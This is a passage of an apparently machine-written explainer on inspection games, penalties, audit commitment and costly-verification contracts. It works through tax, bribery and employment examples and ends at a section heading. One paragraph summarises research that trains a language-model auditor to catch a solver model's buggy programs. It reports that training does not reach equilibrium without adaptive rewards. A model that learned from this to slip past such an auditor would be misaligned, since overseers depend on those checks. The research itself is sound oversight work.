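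The same condition helps to settle a dispute about continuous choices. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen argued that people usually choose how much to offend, not just whether to, and found that penalties then matter. Franckx reports that Tsebelis attributed this finding to the non-linear payoffs in their model. A speeding example supports Tsebelis. Suppose drivers can choose any speed, each check costs the police 5 points, and catching a driver is worth 1 point for every km/h over the limit. The police would check everybody if drivers went more than 5 km/h over the limit, and nobody if they went less than 5 over. Drivers therefore settle at 5 km/h over the limit whatever the fine, even though their choice is continuous. A higher fine slows them down only if further checks cost the police more than earlier ones, or bring in less.

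Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered his critics with two further models, one with incomplete information on both sides and one with more than two strategies. In both, penalties still changed what the police did but not the level of crime. The example with differing inspectors also has incomplete information on both sides, yet penalties do reduce violations there. The effect of penalties therefore depends on how widely the inspectors' costs vary, rather than on incomplete information itself.

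Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's game using findings from mostly British studies. He found that harsher punishment may affect offending, but less reliably than crime prevention that rewards people for obeying the law. However, this comparison holds only if the authority leaves enforcement and punishment unchanged, and Tsebelis's argument is about how enforcement changes.

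### When the penalty matters to the inspector

Chiarini and Marzano raise a different objection, that Tsebelis treats the two players' payoffs as independent. In their tax game, a caught evader pays the agency the tax plus a fine. Suppose the tax is 100 and an audit costs 30. With a fine of 50% of the tax, catching an evader brings in 150, so the evasion rate is 30/150, or 20%, and the agency audits two-thirds of taxpayers. With a fine of 100%, evasion falls to 15% and audits to 50%. The agency's average revenue per taxpayer, net of audit costs, rises from 80 to 85, while taxpayers pay 100 on average in both cases.

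This resembles the case of the employer who keeps the fine. Chiarini and Marzano think the players' payoffs must be linked in any crime game, but their argument needs the penalty to affect the inspector's reward, and for salaried police that effect may be weak. It could even be negative if the authority that pays for inspections also pays for prisons, because a longer sentence then makes each catch less valuable to it, and violations would rise.

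### A crime that takes two people

Corruption needs both a briber and an official who delivers the favour, so a government can choose which of them to punish harder. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, added an inspector to a model of bribery. The official keeps the bribe whether or not he delivers the favour, but feels some social pressure to deliver it. The inspector gains more from catching a bribe if the official delivered the favour.

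Suppose a bribe costs 10 points and the favour is worth 40 to the briber. Delivering it is worth 4 points to the official in goodwill. The inspector gains 20 points from catching a completed deal and 5 from catching an unanswered bribe, and loses 5 by inspecting where there was no bribe. The equilibrium then depends on the penalties as follows:

| Penalty on briber | Penalty on official | Inspections | People who bribe | Bribed officials who deliver | Completed deals |
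|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 32.8% | 35% | 11.5% |
| 30 | 10 | 40% | 27.4% | 55% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 20% | 34.5% | 30% | 10.3% |

Tripling the briber's penalty increases corruption. The inspection rate has to leave the official indifferent between delivering and not delivering, and the briber's penalty doesn't affect that choice, so the rate stays at 40%. People would then stop bribing unless officials delivered more often. When they do, each catch is worth more to the inspector, who keeps inspecting although fewer people bribe. Officials deliver on a large enough share of the remaining bribes that the number of completed deals rises. Doubling the official's penalty has the opposite effect.

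Spengler therefore recommends the highest penalty for officials who deliver the favor they were bribed for and the lowest for bribers. German law sets the same maximum for both. The recommendation assumes that nobody can bribe the inspector. Spengler also lists Cox (1994) and others who slightly varied Tsebelis's model and reached different results.

### Does anyone have a reason to follow the equilibrium?

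Other critics doubt that people would play a mixed equilibrium at all. In the employer's game with a wage of 20 points, the worker can guarantee 12 points by working, so shirking is a gamble that yields no more on average.

A *maximin* strategy is the one with the best worst case. The economist Manfred Holler, who obtained a result like Tsebelis's in a 1993 article on pollution control, argued that players may well prefer maximin to a mixed equilibrium whose expected payoff is no higher than what they can guarantee themselves. If the penalty is greater than *g*, the worst case of shirking is worse than working, so a worker who plays maximin always works. Raising the penalty further does not change the worker's behavior.

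An employer who reasons in the same way will inspect every day, because the worst case is −5 points with an inspection and −20 without one. The worker then works, and the employer earns 35 points, 10 more than in the mixed equilibrium. But that pair of actions is not an equilibrium, so it would not last. Caution could explain how strangers behave in a single encounter, but it is a less convincing explanation when the two sides can watch each other for a long time.

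Chiarini and Marzano prefer to explain mixing by private information, following Harsanyi. In their version, taxpayers who privately expect a lighter punishment evade and the others pay, while the agency audits when its own costs are low. They take this as support for the view that tougher sentences deter if punishment is certain. But private information alone doesn't support that conclusion, because when the private differences are small, Harsanyi's players behave almost exactly as the mixed equilibrium predicts. A harsher penalty that brings the agency nothing therefore still hardly changes evasion. Tougher sentences deter in Chiarini and Marzano's game because the agency collects the fine.

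Chiarini and Marzano's evidence for the importance of certainty comes from Italy, which made tax evasion a crime in 1982 under a law nicknamed "handcuffs to the dodgers". Prosecutors received hundreds of thousands of complaints about unpaid withholding tax. Many concerned small or formal offences, the courts could not keep up, and thousands of cases expired. Governments also kept granting amnesties, at least 26 since 1973. Chiarini and Marzano blame the failure on the state's inability to enforce the law, not on severe penalties as such. On that account, the law raised the penalty on paper but hardly changed the penalty an evader could expect. Neither Becker nor Tsebelis would expect such a law to deter anyone, so the case does not help decide between them.

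### What happens while people learn

The *replicator equations* describe how the two rates change when people in very large populations copy others who are doing better. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* derives them from a rule of imitation. Apart from a constant factor, which sets the speed, they are

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*g* − *yp*)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(*xr* − *k*)/*α*

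where *α* is the number of inspectors per citizen. The last bracket in the first equation is the average advantage of violating over complying. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is there because imitation needs both kinds of people, some to copy and some to do the copying. The second equation describes inspectors in the same way, and the inspection rate moves faster when inspectors are few.

The two rates circle around the equilibrium without settling on it, but over a full loop they average out to their equilibrium values. Dividing the second equation by *y*(1 − *y*) gives the speed at which the logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*) changes. This logarithm returns to its starting value after a full loop, so its speed must average zero. The average of *xr* − *k* is then also zero, and the average violation rate is *k*/*r*. Under this kind of learning, penalties therefore have no effect on the average amount of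 crime. Andreozzi had already found cycles with these averages in a 2002 study of populations of equal size.

Penalties do change how far the rates swing. In one example in the 2025 paper, *g* and *r* are 4, *k* is 1, and there is one inspector for every ten citizens. Half the citizens start out offending, and half the inspectors start out inspecting. As the penalty grows very large, crime nearly vanishes for a time and then surges to a peak rate that approaches 100%, although the average stays at 25%.

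In a finite population, chance can end the cycle. If crime falls to zero, it never returns because nobody is left to copy. The same is true of obeying the law, inspecting and not inspecting, so eventually all citizens behave alike and all inspectors behave alike. The paper's simulations used 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with 100,000 runs for each set of payoffs. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very large or barely above the gain from crime. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

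With a light penalty, the inspection rate comes close to 100%, and chance tends to remove the last inspectors who don't inspect. Crime then dies out because inspection is certain and the penalty *p* is still greater than the gain from crime *g*. With a very large penalty, the crime rate comes so close to zero that chance tends to remove the last criminals.

The result for very large penalties depends heavily on how the model sets the speed of learning. The model divides every gain from switching by the largest gain that anyone in either population could make. Raising the penalty on citizens makes the inspectors' gains small by comparison, so inspectors learn more slowly and crime can disappear before they react. The paper attributes the effect to this slowness. Nothing in police work suggests that officers learn more slowly when speeding fines go up, so the result is weak support for harsh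 penalties. The model also leaves out anyone who tries crime without having seen somebody else succeed at it. Where everyone obeys the law and nobody inspects, one such person would be enough to bring crime back.

When inspectors are extremely scarce, the penalty stops affecting the outcome even in the finite model, because inspectors adapt so fast that only the initial level of crime matters. If crime starts above *k*/*r*, they all begin to inspect and never stop, and crime disappears. If it starts below *k*/*r*, they all stop inspecting, and crime spreads to the whole population. A town that starts with little crime would therefore end up with more crime than a town that starts with a lot.

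The failure to settle at the equilibrium matters when AI systems are trained to check one another. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a paper from Princeton University, describes training two language models together. The solver writes a program or declines to answer, and the auditor writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the program pass. The paper shows that the rewards can place the game's mixed equilibrium anywhere, but that training does not generally move the models toward it. The researchers therefore used an algorithm that chose among eight sets of rewards after each round of training, based on how well the pair had done. On programming problems held back from training, the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed around 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards. On a separate benchmark the share was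 57%, against 84% with the simpler of the two fixed sets, but the solver also solved fewer problems because it declined to answer much more often. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be luck.

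## What does an inspector gain by committing to a policy in advance?

Harsher penalties fail to deter violations in Tsebelis's game because inspectors cut back as soon as violations fall. An inspector who could commit to an inspection rate would be playing the leadership version of the game, in which the inspectee knows the rate but not whether an inspection will come that day. Von Stengel describes this commitment as a "roulette wheel" that decides each time whether the inspector checks, with odds that both sides can verify.

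The outcome of each spin must stay hidden until the inspectee has acted. If the worker in the employment example could see the result each morning, they would work on inspection days and shirk on the others. With inspections on 40% of days, the employer would average 2 points a day, far below the 25 it would get without any promise.

### Why a rate just above the threshold is enough

The worker earns 12 points by working, 20 by shirking undetected, and nothing if caught shirking. If the employer promises to inspect 41% of the time, shirking earns an average of 11.8 points, so the worker works every day. The employer then earns 40 points minus the cost of inspections, or 37.95 points a day. If the employer promises 39%, shirking earns an average of 12.2 points, so the worker never works. The employer then loses 14.15 points a day, which is about 52 points worse than with 41% inspection.

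At exactly 40% the worker is indifferent between working and shirking. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what suits the inspector. Von Stengel justifies this by noting that if the worker did anything else at 40%, the employer could promise a slightly higher rate and get full compliance anyway. An employer who is unsure of the worker's effort cost should err on the high side, because a rate slightly too high wastes only a fraction of a point, while one slightly too low loses the output. If effort costs range evenly from 7.5 to 8.5 points across workers, the best promise is 42.5%, which is high enough to make even the worker with the highest effort cost comply and still leaves the employer with about 37.9 points.

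Commitment is worth more when inspections are more expensive:

| Cost of an inspection | Employer's payoff without commitment | Employer's payoff with commitment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 32.5 | 39 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 38 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 36 | 26 |
| 15 | −5 | 34 | 39 |
| 25 | −20 | 30 | 50 |

Shirking rises with the cost of an inspection unless the employer commits to a policy, in which case the worker never shirks and the employer pays only the wage and the cost of inspections. In the last row, an inspection costs more than the 20-point wage it could save, so an employer deciding day by day would never inspect. A committed employer still inspects, because inspections keep the worker producing 60 points of output. Hiring the worker stops being worthwhile at an inspection cost of 13⅓ points without commitment and 100 points with it.

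The inspector's gain from a catch, *r*, no longer affects the calculation, since nobody is ever caught. Von Stengel's result likewise holds however large the inspector's loss from a discovered violation would be. The penalty still matters, as Becker expected, and raising it from 20 points to 25 lets the employer promise inspections on 32% of days instead of 40%, with no shirking in either case.

The worker earns 12 points with or without the employer's promise, as long as the employer would have inspected without one. The inspector's advantage is an instance of a general theorem. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a player who can commit first does at least as well in equilibrium as when both players move at once.

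### Why the inspectee may not believe the promise

Once the worker believes the promise and works every day, each inspection costs the employer 5 points and finds nothing, so the employer would do better not to inspect. A worker who foresees this will ignore the promise and go back to shirking 25% of the time.

The more often an inspectee faces a possible inspection, the harder it is for the inspector to break a promise unnoticed. If the employer promised a 40% chance of inspection each day and kept the promise, a worker would go ten days in a row without an inspection only 0.6% of the time, so the worker would soon suspect an employer who cheated. A taxpayer promised a 1% chance of an audit each year can't check the promise this way, because even if the agency kept its word, the taxpayer would have a 37% chance of going a hundred years without an audit. For taxpayers to check, someone would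 have to publish the total number of audits or make the draw in public. Von Stengel suggests that an arms control treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and specify a public randomizing device. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that an inspector tells the inspectee its procedures beforehand, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the inspectee then complies, even if inspections sometimes raise false alarms.

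Keeping the commitment also makes an inspector's accounts look bad, because an inspector who deters every violation collects no fines. If the inspector's budget depends on results such as fines, the inspector is under pressure to abandon a policy that works.

Sometimes an inspector can promise a range but not a precise rate, for example by hiring enough staff to guarantee a minimum. If the employer can guarantee inspections on at least half of all days, the worker works, and the employer inspects on exactly half the days and earns 37.5 points. If the most the employer can guarantee is 30%, the guarantee does not help, because the worker would shirk at that rate. They return to the old equilibrium, in which the employer earns 25 points. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, studied partial promises in leader-follower games generally. When the leader's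 options divide the possible actions into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between the payoffs with full commitment and with none. With other sets of options, the leader can end up worse off than with no power to commit.

Contracts, a separate reason to inspect, or patience can sometimes replace committing in advance. In separate work, Andreozzi found that a patient inspector behaves as if it had committed when it faces a population that responds only to present conditions. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also consider a forward-looking inspector, who takes into account how enforcement now will change the crime rate later.

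The replicator equations show why patience helps. When fewer than 25% of an employer's workers shirk, a short-sighted employer stops inspecting. A patient one keeps inspecting, because shirking would otherwise spread and each additional shirker costs far more than the inspections. The best long-run policy brings shirking down to some level below 25% and holds it there by inspecting 40% of the time. The more weight the employer gives to the future, the closer that level is to zero. The policy works even if workers don't believe an announcement, because they react to what they see happening. An official who expects to leave next year has less reason to be patient.

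### When the inspector would rather have violations

Commitment helps the inspector, but it doesn't always help the public. The inspector's gain is the violation rate without commitment multiplied by its average loss per violation, after subtracting what it recovers from catching violators. The employer loses 60 points of output on each day of shirking. Inspections recover the 20-point wage 40% of the time, or 8 points on average, so the net loss is 52 points. Without commitment, shirking happens on a quarter of days, so ending it gains the employer an average of 13 points a day.

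The same calculation for the Munich trains, with a 3-euro fare, a 60-euro fine and checks on one passenger in twenty, gives a gain of zero from committing. The operator collects an average of 3 euros per passenger whether passengers buy tickets or risk the fine.

Suppose the operator hires a contractor who keeps the fines and has no share in the fares. If the contractor commits to checking 5.1% of passengers, everyone buys a ticket and the contractor pays for checks that bring in nothing. At 4.9%, everyone travels without a ticket, and the contractor collects 2.94 euros in fines per passenger and spends about 7 cents per passenger on checks. A contractor who can commit will therefore choose a rate just too low to deter fare evasion. Von Stengel's result that commitment brings full compliance does not apply here, because it requires the inspector to prefer compliance at the threshold rate.

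Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, showed that with the inspector as leader, stronger incentives to enforce the law can make violations more frequent. The effect can be gradual when people differ. Suppose gains from violating range evenly from 0 to 16 points, the penalty is 20 and a check costs the police 5. Every violation costs the police 12 points in public complaints, caught or not, and they receive a bounty for each catch:

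| Bounty per catch | Violations without commitment | Violations with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 25 | 20% | 30% |
| 40 | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Police who decide case by case take the number of violators as given, so a larger bounty makes them check more, and violations fall. Police who commit in advance take into account that each extra check deters violators who would have earned them a bounty. At a bounty of 10 points, the complaints matter more and they check 80% of people, which deters everyone, but at 40 points they check only half.

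Tsebelis's advice to reduce crime by changing the payoffs of the police works if the police don't commit to a policy in advance, but backfires if they do. A patient police force would have the same motive as a committed one to keep violations going. How much this matters in practice depends on whether police forces consider bounty income when they plan enforcement, which the theory can't settle. The risk is easiest to imagine where a private firm depends on the fines it collects.

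### Two models of the tax office

Tax auditing is a good test of the commitment assumption because some economists have modeled it both with and without commitment. In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) let the tax agency commit to an audit policy. They compared random audits with an *audit cutoff*, under which the agency audits people who report income below a set level and no one else. The cutoff never did worse than random audits, and when taxes and fines were fixed sums, it was the cheapest way to get truthful returns.

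Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article about this research, describes what happens when a tax agency announces an income cutoff and audits everyone who reports less. People with incomes above the cutoff can safely under-report down to it, while people below it report truthfully because they are certain to be audited. The agency therefore audits only people who have no reason to lie, but it must keep auditing them, or richer taxpayers would report even less. Kim Border and Joel Sobel then found a more efficient scheme, in which the chance of an audit falls as reported income rises and people found to be honest in an audit receive a rebate. Border did not expect rebates ever to become law.

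In the 1986 model by Graetz and colleagues, the agency does not commit to an audit policy in advance. Each taxpayer has a high or a low income and reports one or the other. Low earners report truthfully and the agency never audits a high report, so it only has to decide whether to audit low reports, some of which come from high earners who are lying.

Suppose there are 120 taxpayers. Sixty have high incomes and owe 30 points each, and sixty have low incomes and owe 10. Twelve of the high earners always report honestly, while the other 48 lie if they expect to gain from it. A liar who is caught pays the 30 points plus a fine of 20, so the agency collects 40 points more by catching a liar than by accepting the low report. An audit costs the agency 10 points, and taxpayers are risk-neutral.

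A liar saves 20 points if the agency doesn't audit and loses 20 if it does, so high earners are indifferent between lying and reporting honestly when the agency audits half of the low reports. An audit pays for itself if at least one low report in four is false. With 60 honest low reports, there must be 20 false ones to reach that share. In equilibrium, 20 high earners lie, and the agency audits 40 of the 80 low reports and catches 10 liars. Its revenue after audit costs is 2,000 points.

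If the agency could commit to auditing just over half of the low reports, no one would lie. With fewer low reports, it would make only 30 audits and keep 2,100 points. Committing to audit a random half of all returns would also keep everyone honest, but it would take 60 audits and leave 1,800 points. In this example, the agency does better by using the returns to choose audits, without committing to a policy, than by committing to a policy that ignores the returns.

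The gap widens as audits become more expensive:

| Cost of an audit | False returns, no commitment | Audits, no commitment | Net revenue, no commitment | Net revenue with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 15 | 36 | 48 | 1,680 | 1,950 |
| 20 | 48 | 0 | 1,440 | 1,800 |

The second row illustrates a result that Graetz and his co-authors prove for their model in general. A costlier audit leaves each low report's chance of an audit unchanged but increases the total number of audits, because there are more low reports. In the last row, the agency stops auditing. Even if all 48 strategic taxpayers lie, only 44% of low reports are false, and an audit that costs 20 points is worthwhile only if at least half are. In the basic inspection game, checks stop only when one costs more than a catch is worth. Here they stop at a much lower cost, because honest low earners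 also file low reports.

The model also casts doubt on a common explanation for tax evasion. Roscoe Egger, then the head of the Internal Revenue Service, worried that fewer Americans were complying out of habit. But if the twelve habitually honest taxpayers in the example began to calculate whether to lie, there would still be 20 liars, since a twenty-first would make it worthwhile to audit every low report. Graetz and his co-authors called this conclusion provocative and warned against basing policy on it. The conclusion depends on the agency being able to make as many audits as it likes. It also fails if very few people are willing to lie, because the agency then makes no audits and each new liar adds to the total.

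Higher taxes reduce evasion in the model for a similar reason. If high earners owe 40 points instead of 30, catching a liar is worth 50 to the agency, and only 15 high earners lie. Louis Wilde, one of the economists, pointed out that evasion of capital gains tax was a serious problem even though the rate was low, but he admitted that this was not hard evidence because capital gains are also easy to hide.

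Which model fits depends on how the agency chooses its audits, and the IRS used several methods in 1986. Every two or three years it audited about 50,000 randomly chosen returns line by line. It used the results to build a formula that scored all other returns, and audited those with high scores. The IRS kept the formula secret, which Caltech gives as a reason the economists stopped assuming commitment. In principle, an inspector can commit to an announced audit rate and still hide whom it will pick, but taxpayers who can't see the formula can't tell whether the agency has stuck to it.

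The IRS came closest to commitment when its computers compared tax returns with the wage reports that employers send in. Everyone knew that a mismatch would lead to an audit, so lying about wages was futile. Wilde concluded that the agency should extend third-party reporting instead of fine-tuning its audits, because this would take away many taxpayers' opportunity to cheat. A promise to match returns by computer is also easier to believe than other promises to inspect, because the agency would save very little by skipping the checks.

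## What contract should a principal write when checking is costly?

So far, the inspector has mostly taken the wage and the penalty as given and chosen only how often to check. A principal who writes the contract also sets the payments, and can often check less by changing who pays what and when. From here on, the principal can commit to the whole contract, including checks where it expects to find nothing.

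### Why the contract looks like a loan

An entrepreneur needs 30 points for a project that will return between 0 and 100 points, with every amount equally likely. Only the entrepreneur will see the return, but an investor can verify it for 5 points. The investor has to get 30 points back on average after paying for any checks. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) introduced this kind of problem, which economists still call costly state verification.

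Suppose the contract settles in advance which reports the investor will verify. The investor must then ask for the same payment, *D*, after every report it doesn't verify, because otherwise the entrepreneur would always make the unverified report with the smallest payment. An entrepreneur whose return is below *D* can't pay it and has to submit to a check.

After a check, the investor should take the whole return. If it left the entrepreneur a share, it would need a larger *D* to make up the difference, and more returns would then fall short of *D* and need checking. An investor who takes everything receives *D* − *D*²/200 on average and spends an average of *D*/20 on checks. With *D* at 40, it nets 40 − 8 − 2 = 30 points. An investor who took only half of each checked return would need a *D* of 60 to net the same 30 points, and would spend 3 points on checks instead of 2.

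The result is a loan in which the entrepreneur owes 40 points and, if the project earns less, goes bankrupt and hands over everything after an audit. Gale and Hellwig (1985) proved in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* that the standard debt contract is optimal in a simple model of borrowing and lending. They also found that whenever there is some chance of a costly bankruptcy, firms invest less than they would if lenders could see the return.

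Townsend wanted to explain insurance deductibles as well as bonds. A policyholder pays a premium and files a claim only when the loss exceeds some threshold, because small losses aren't worth the cost of verifying. The policyholder is risk-averse, so a check leads to a different outcome than under the investor's loan, which leaves the entrepreneur with nothing when the project does badly. If the insurer is risk-neutral and each check costs the same, Townsend's insurance contract leaves every policyholder who files a claim with the same amount, however large the loss was.

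### Auditing some of the low reports

In these contracts, the report alone determines whether a check follows. Townsend showed in the same paper that making some checks random can be better, and called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme".

Take a tax agency whose high earners have 100 points and owe 40, while its low earners have 10 and owe all of it. Anyone who reports a low income pays 10, but if an audit exposes a lie, the agency takes all 100. When the agency audits a share *y* of low reports, a high earner who lies pays 100*y* + 10(1 − *y*) on average. That equals the 40 points that an honest high earner pays when

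*y* = (40 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 1/3

If half of all reports are low and an audit costs 6 points, auditing every low report costs an average of 3 points per taxpayer. Auditing a third of them costs an average of 1 point, and everyone still reports honestly.

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied this problem when the agent can have many levels of wealth and the principal can never make a net payment to the agent. Their solution is the scheme of falling audit rates and rebates described earlier, in which audits are generally random.

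Rebates help because only honest people can collect them. Suppose the low earners have 15 points instead of 10. The agency can charge them 14.3 points when it doesn't audit and nothing when it does, which still averages 10. A liar who escapes an audit now pays 14.3 points rather than 10, so the agency needs to audit only 30% of low reports.

The investor with the loan can't audit fewer bankruptcies in the same way. An entrepreneur with a return of 30 owes all 30. Reporting a return of 10 risks nothing, because an audit would take the same 30 points they would pay if honest. Any chance of escaping the audit therefore makes the lie worthwhile. Random audits deter only people who keep something by being honest. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) calls a scheme efficient if no other scheme collects at least as much from every type of agent with fewer audits. It shows that,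 among efficient schemes, only those that collect the same revenue as a debt contract can do without random audits.

To use random audits, the investor has to take less from middling projects and more from the best ones, as it would with a share of the profits. Each of these contracts gives the investor 30 points on average:

| Contract | Reports audited | Average cost of audits | Entrepreneur's average payoff |
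|---|---|---|---|
| Loan of 40, audit after every default | 40% | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 70% of the return, audit of every report | 100% | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 64.3% of the return, random audits | 42.8% | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| 63.3% of the return on average, random audits and refunds | 32.6% | 1.6 | 18.4 |

In the third contract, the investor audits 64% of the entrepreneurs who report no return, 47% of those who report 50 and hardly any who report close to 100. Random audits make a profit share almost as cheap as the loan, and refunds make it slightly cheaper than the loan. The loan has a practical advantage, though, because everyone can see whether an audit followed a default, while an entrepreneur can't easily tell whether the investor audited with the promised odds.

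### What limits the penalty

The audit rate in the tax example depends on how much the agency can take from a liar. If it could take 1,000 points instead of 100, it would need to audit only 3% of low reports. If it could take 10,000, it would need to audit 0.3%. A larger penalty always allows a cheaper contract, but there is no cheapest one, because an agency that made no audits would deter nobody. Townsend pointed out the same problem for agents whose utility falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero.

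This is Becker's advice to combine high penalties with few checks, taken to its extreme. The problem has a solution only if something caps the penalty. In most of these models the cap is *limited liability*, which means agents can't lose more than they have.

Risk aversion makes lying easier to deter, but it also makes refunds less useful. Suppose a high earner's utility is the square root of the points they keep. They keep 60 points if they report honestly, and either 90 or nothing if they lie. Auditing 18% of low reports is then enough to deter lying, compared with 33% for people who don't mind risk. A refund, however, makes an honest person's tax bill a gamble too. A small refund is still worth offering, because a small gamble does a risk-averse person very little harm, but waiving the whole bill may not be.

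Random audits also weaken the case for a deductible. *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* (1999) considers policyholders who become more willing to take a given gamble as they grow richer. The optimal contract may then pay something on small claims, and payments need not rise steadily with the loss.

### Paying for hidden effort

Unlike entrepreneurs and taxpayers, who hide a result, a worker hides an action. The employer in the earlier examples paid a wage of 20 points for a job that earned her 60 and cost the worker 8 points of effort. Here she chooses the wage *w* as well as the inspection rate *y*. As before, the worker works if the inspection rate is at least the effort cost divided by the wage. The employer therefore sets *y* at 8/*w* and spends *w* + 8*k*/*w* a day, where *k* is again the cost of an inspection. If *k* is more than 8, she spends least when *w* is the square root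 of 8*k*. If *k* is less than 8, she spends least by paying the worker just enough to cover the effort and inspecting every day.

| Cost of an inspection | Wage | Inspection | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 18 | 12 | 67% | 36 | 4 |
| 32 | 16 | 50% | 28 | 8 |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 20 | 12 |

The wage of 20 points is the employer's best choice when an inspection costs 50 points, not when it costs 5. As inspections become more expensive, the employer pays more and inspects less, and the worker is better off. Agents can therefore gain by making themselves hard to inspect.

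Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, proved that the same pattern holds when the agent, who might be a drug company or an online platform, chooses both how much effort to make and whether to take a costly safety precaution. The principal pays the agent a share of the proceeds, but pays nothing if there is an accident or if an inspection shows that the agent skipped the precaution.

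The risk of an accident gives the agent some reason to be careful, but often not enough. Suppose a job earns 60 points, the precaution costs the agent 8, and skipping it leads to an accident one time in ten. Even an agent who kept all 60 points would save 8 by skipping the precaution and lose only 6 on average, so no share of the proceeds can make this agent careful without inspections.

Fallah and Jordan found that the inspection rate can fall when precautions become more expensive, even though the agent is then more tempted to skip them. For example, suppose the agent can do a basic job, which earns 40 points and takes no effort, or a thorough one, which earns 100 points and takes effort worth 42 points. An inspection costs 10 points, and accidents are too rare to affect the agent's choice.

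- If the precaution costs 2.5 points, the principal does best to settle for the basic job. It pays the agent 12.5% of the proceeds, or 5 points, and inspects half the time.
- If the precaution costs 4 points, so low a share would require even more inspections. The principal does better to offer 70%, at which the agent is willing to do the thorough job. The agent then has so much to lose that inspecting 14% of the time is enough.

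### Bonuses for a clean inspection

In the basic game, a bonus for workers whom an inspection finds working raised shirking because it gave the employer a reason to inspect less. An employer who has committed to an inspection rate can't respond that way, so the bonus deters shirking. She could inspect one day in ten, pay 80 points if she finds the worker working, and pay nothing on the other days. The worker would earn 8 points a day on average, just enough to cover the effort, and the employer would spend 8.5 points, including the cost of inspections. If she inspected one day in a hundred and paid 800 points, she would spend 8.05. She can always spend less by inspecting more rarely and paying a larger bonus, so there is again no best contract. Few workers would accept a contract that usually pays nothing for months.

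Fallah and Jordan describe a 1991 article by Jost in which the principal either inspects or pays the agent what the inspection would have cost. Because both options cost the same, the principal has no reason to skip the inspection. In *Dynamic contracts with random monitoring*, Barbos (2019) studied contracts that cover many tasks over a long period and found that some agents receive a reward when a check shows they complied, but that the reward shrinks as they grow richer.

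*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) rules out bonuses. The principal recommends an action and promises a payment if the project succeeds. An inspection can only cancel that payment, and only if it shows that the agent did something else. Even under this restriction, random inspections can be far better for the principal than a fixed rule about what to inspect.

The proof uses an example, simplified here to ten possible actions. Success is worth 1,024 points. The hardest action always succeeds and costs the agent 1,014 points, leaving a surplus of 10. Each easier action is about half as likely to succeed as the next harder one and costs about half as much. Inspecting an action costs 10 points, so inspecting every time would use up the whole surplus. If the principal never inspects, it has to pay the agent enough to make the hard actions more attractive than the easy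 ones, and it keeps at most 2 points. If it inspects half the time, it can pay exactly 1,014 points for success and keep 5.

The principal therefore earns two and a half times as much by inspecting at random. In this family of examples, the factor is at least *n*/4 with *n* actions, so it grows without limit as *n* increases. The examples are extreme, because the surplus is less than 1% of the project's value and exactly equals the cost of an inspection. They don't show how much a principal usually loses by using a fixed rule.

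The best random scheme can be hard to find because the principal has to choose a probability for every combination of actions it might inspect. Ezra and his co-authors gave an efficient algorithm for cases where the cost of adding an action to an inspection never rises as the inspection covers more actions. For a somewhat broader class of costs, they proved that any algorithm needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

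### Checks without payments

Some principals can't use money to influence the agent. For example, a university president may have one new post to give to one of two departments. Both want it, and each knows how valuable the post would be there. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the president can verify a department's claim at a cost of 10 points. The only penalty for a false claim is that the other department gets the post.

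If the president picks a department at random, the post is worth 50 points on average. If she verifies the higher claim every time, both departments stay honest and she gets 56.7 points after the cost of checks. She does better by favoring one department, which gets the post without a check unless the other claims a value above 45. In that case, she verifies the higher claim. This brings in 59.6 points because she avoids checking when the other department's claim is low. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman proved in 2014 that the best mechanisms for such problems have this form.

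In other cases, one agent knows all of the options but has its own preferences among them. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) asked how a principal should combine the agent's advice with its own inspections. Suppose that one of a hundred building sites is worth 100 points, the rest are worthless, and an inspection costs 2 points. A principal who searched alone would inspect about 50 sites on average, spending about 100 points to find a site worth 100. It could instead ask the agent to propose a site, inspect that site, and accept it only if it is good. The agent gets nothing from a rejected proposal, so it proposes the good site, and the principal keeps 98 points.

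Asking for a proposal and inspecting it can also be a mistake. If every site is worth about 50 points and an inspection costs 60, the principal should pick one without inspecting. Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed that neither searching alone nor inspecting a single proposal guarantees any fixed fraction of what the best mechanism would earn. But if the agent's advice is free, the better of two simple methods earns at least a third of that amount. One is to take the option with the highest expected value without inspecting anything, and the other is to inspect a single proposal and accept it if it is good enough.

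No mechanism can earn more than the highest expected value of any option plus the average value of the best option after subtracting its inspection cost. Picking the option with the highest expected value without inspecting it earns the first amount, and inspecting a single proposal can earn at least half of the second. The better of these two methods therefore earns at least a third of the total. Choosing the better method can't guarantee more than a third in general, but it guarantees half if every option costs the same to inspect.

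### Deciding whether to check after a cheap first look

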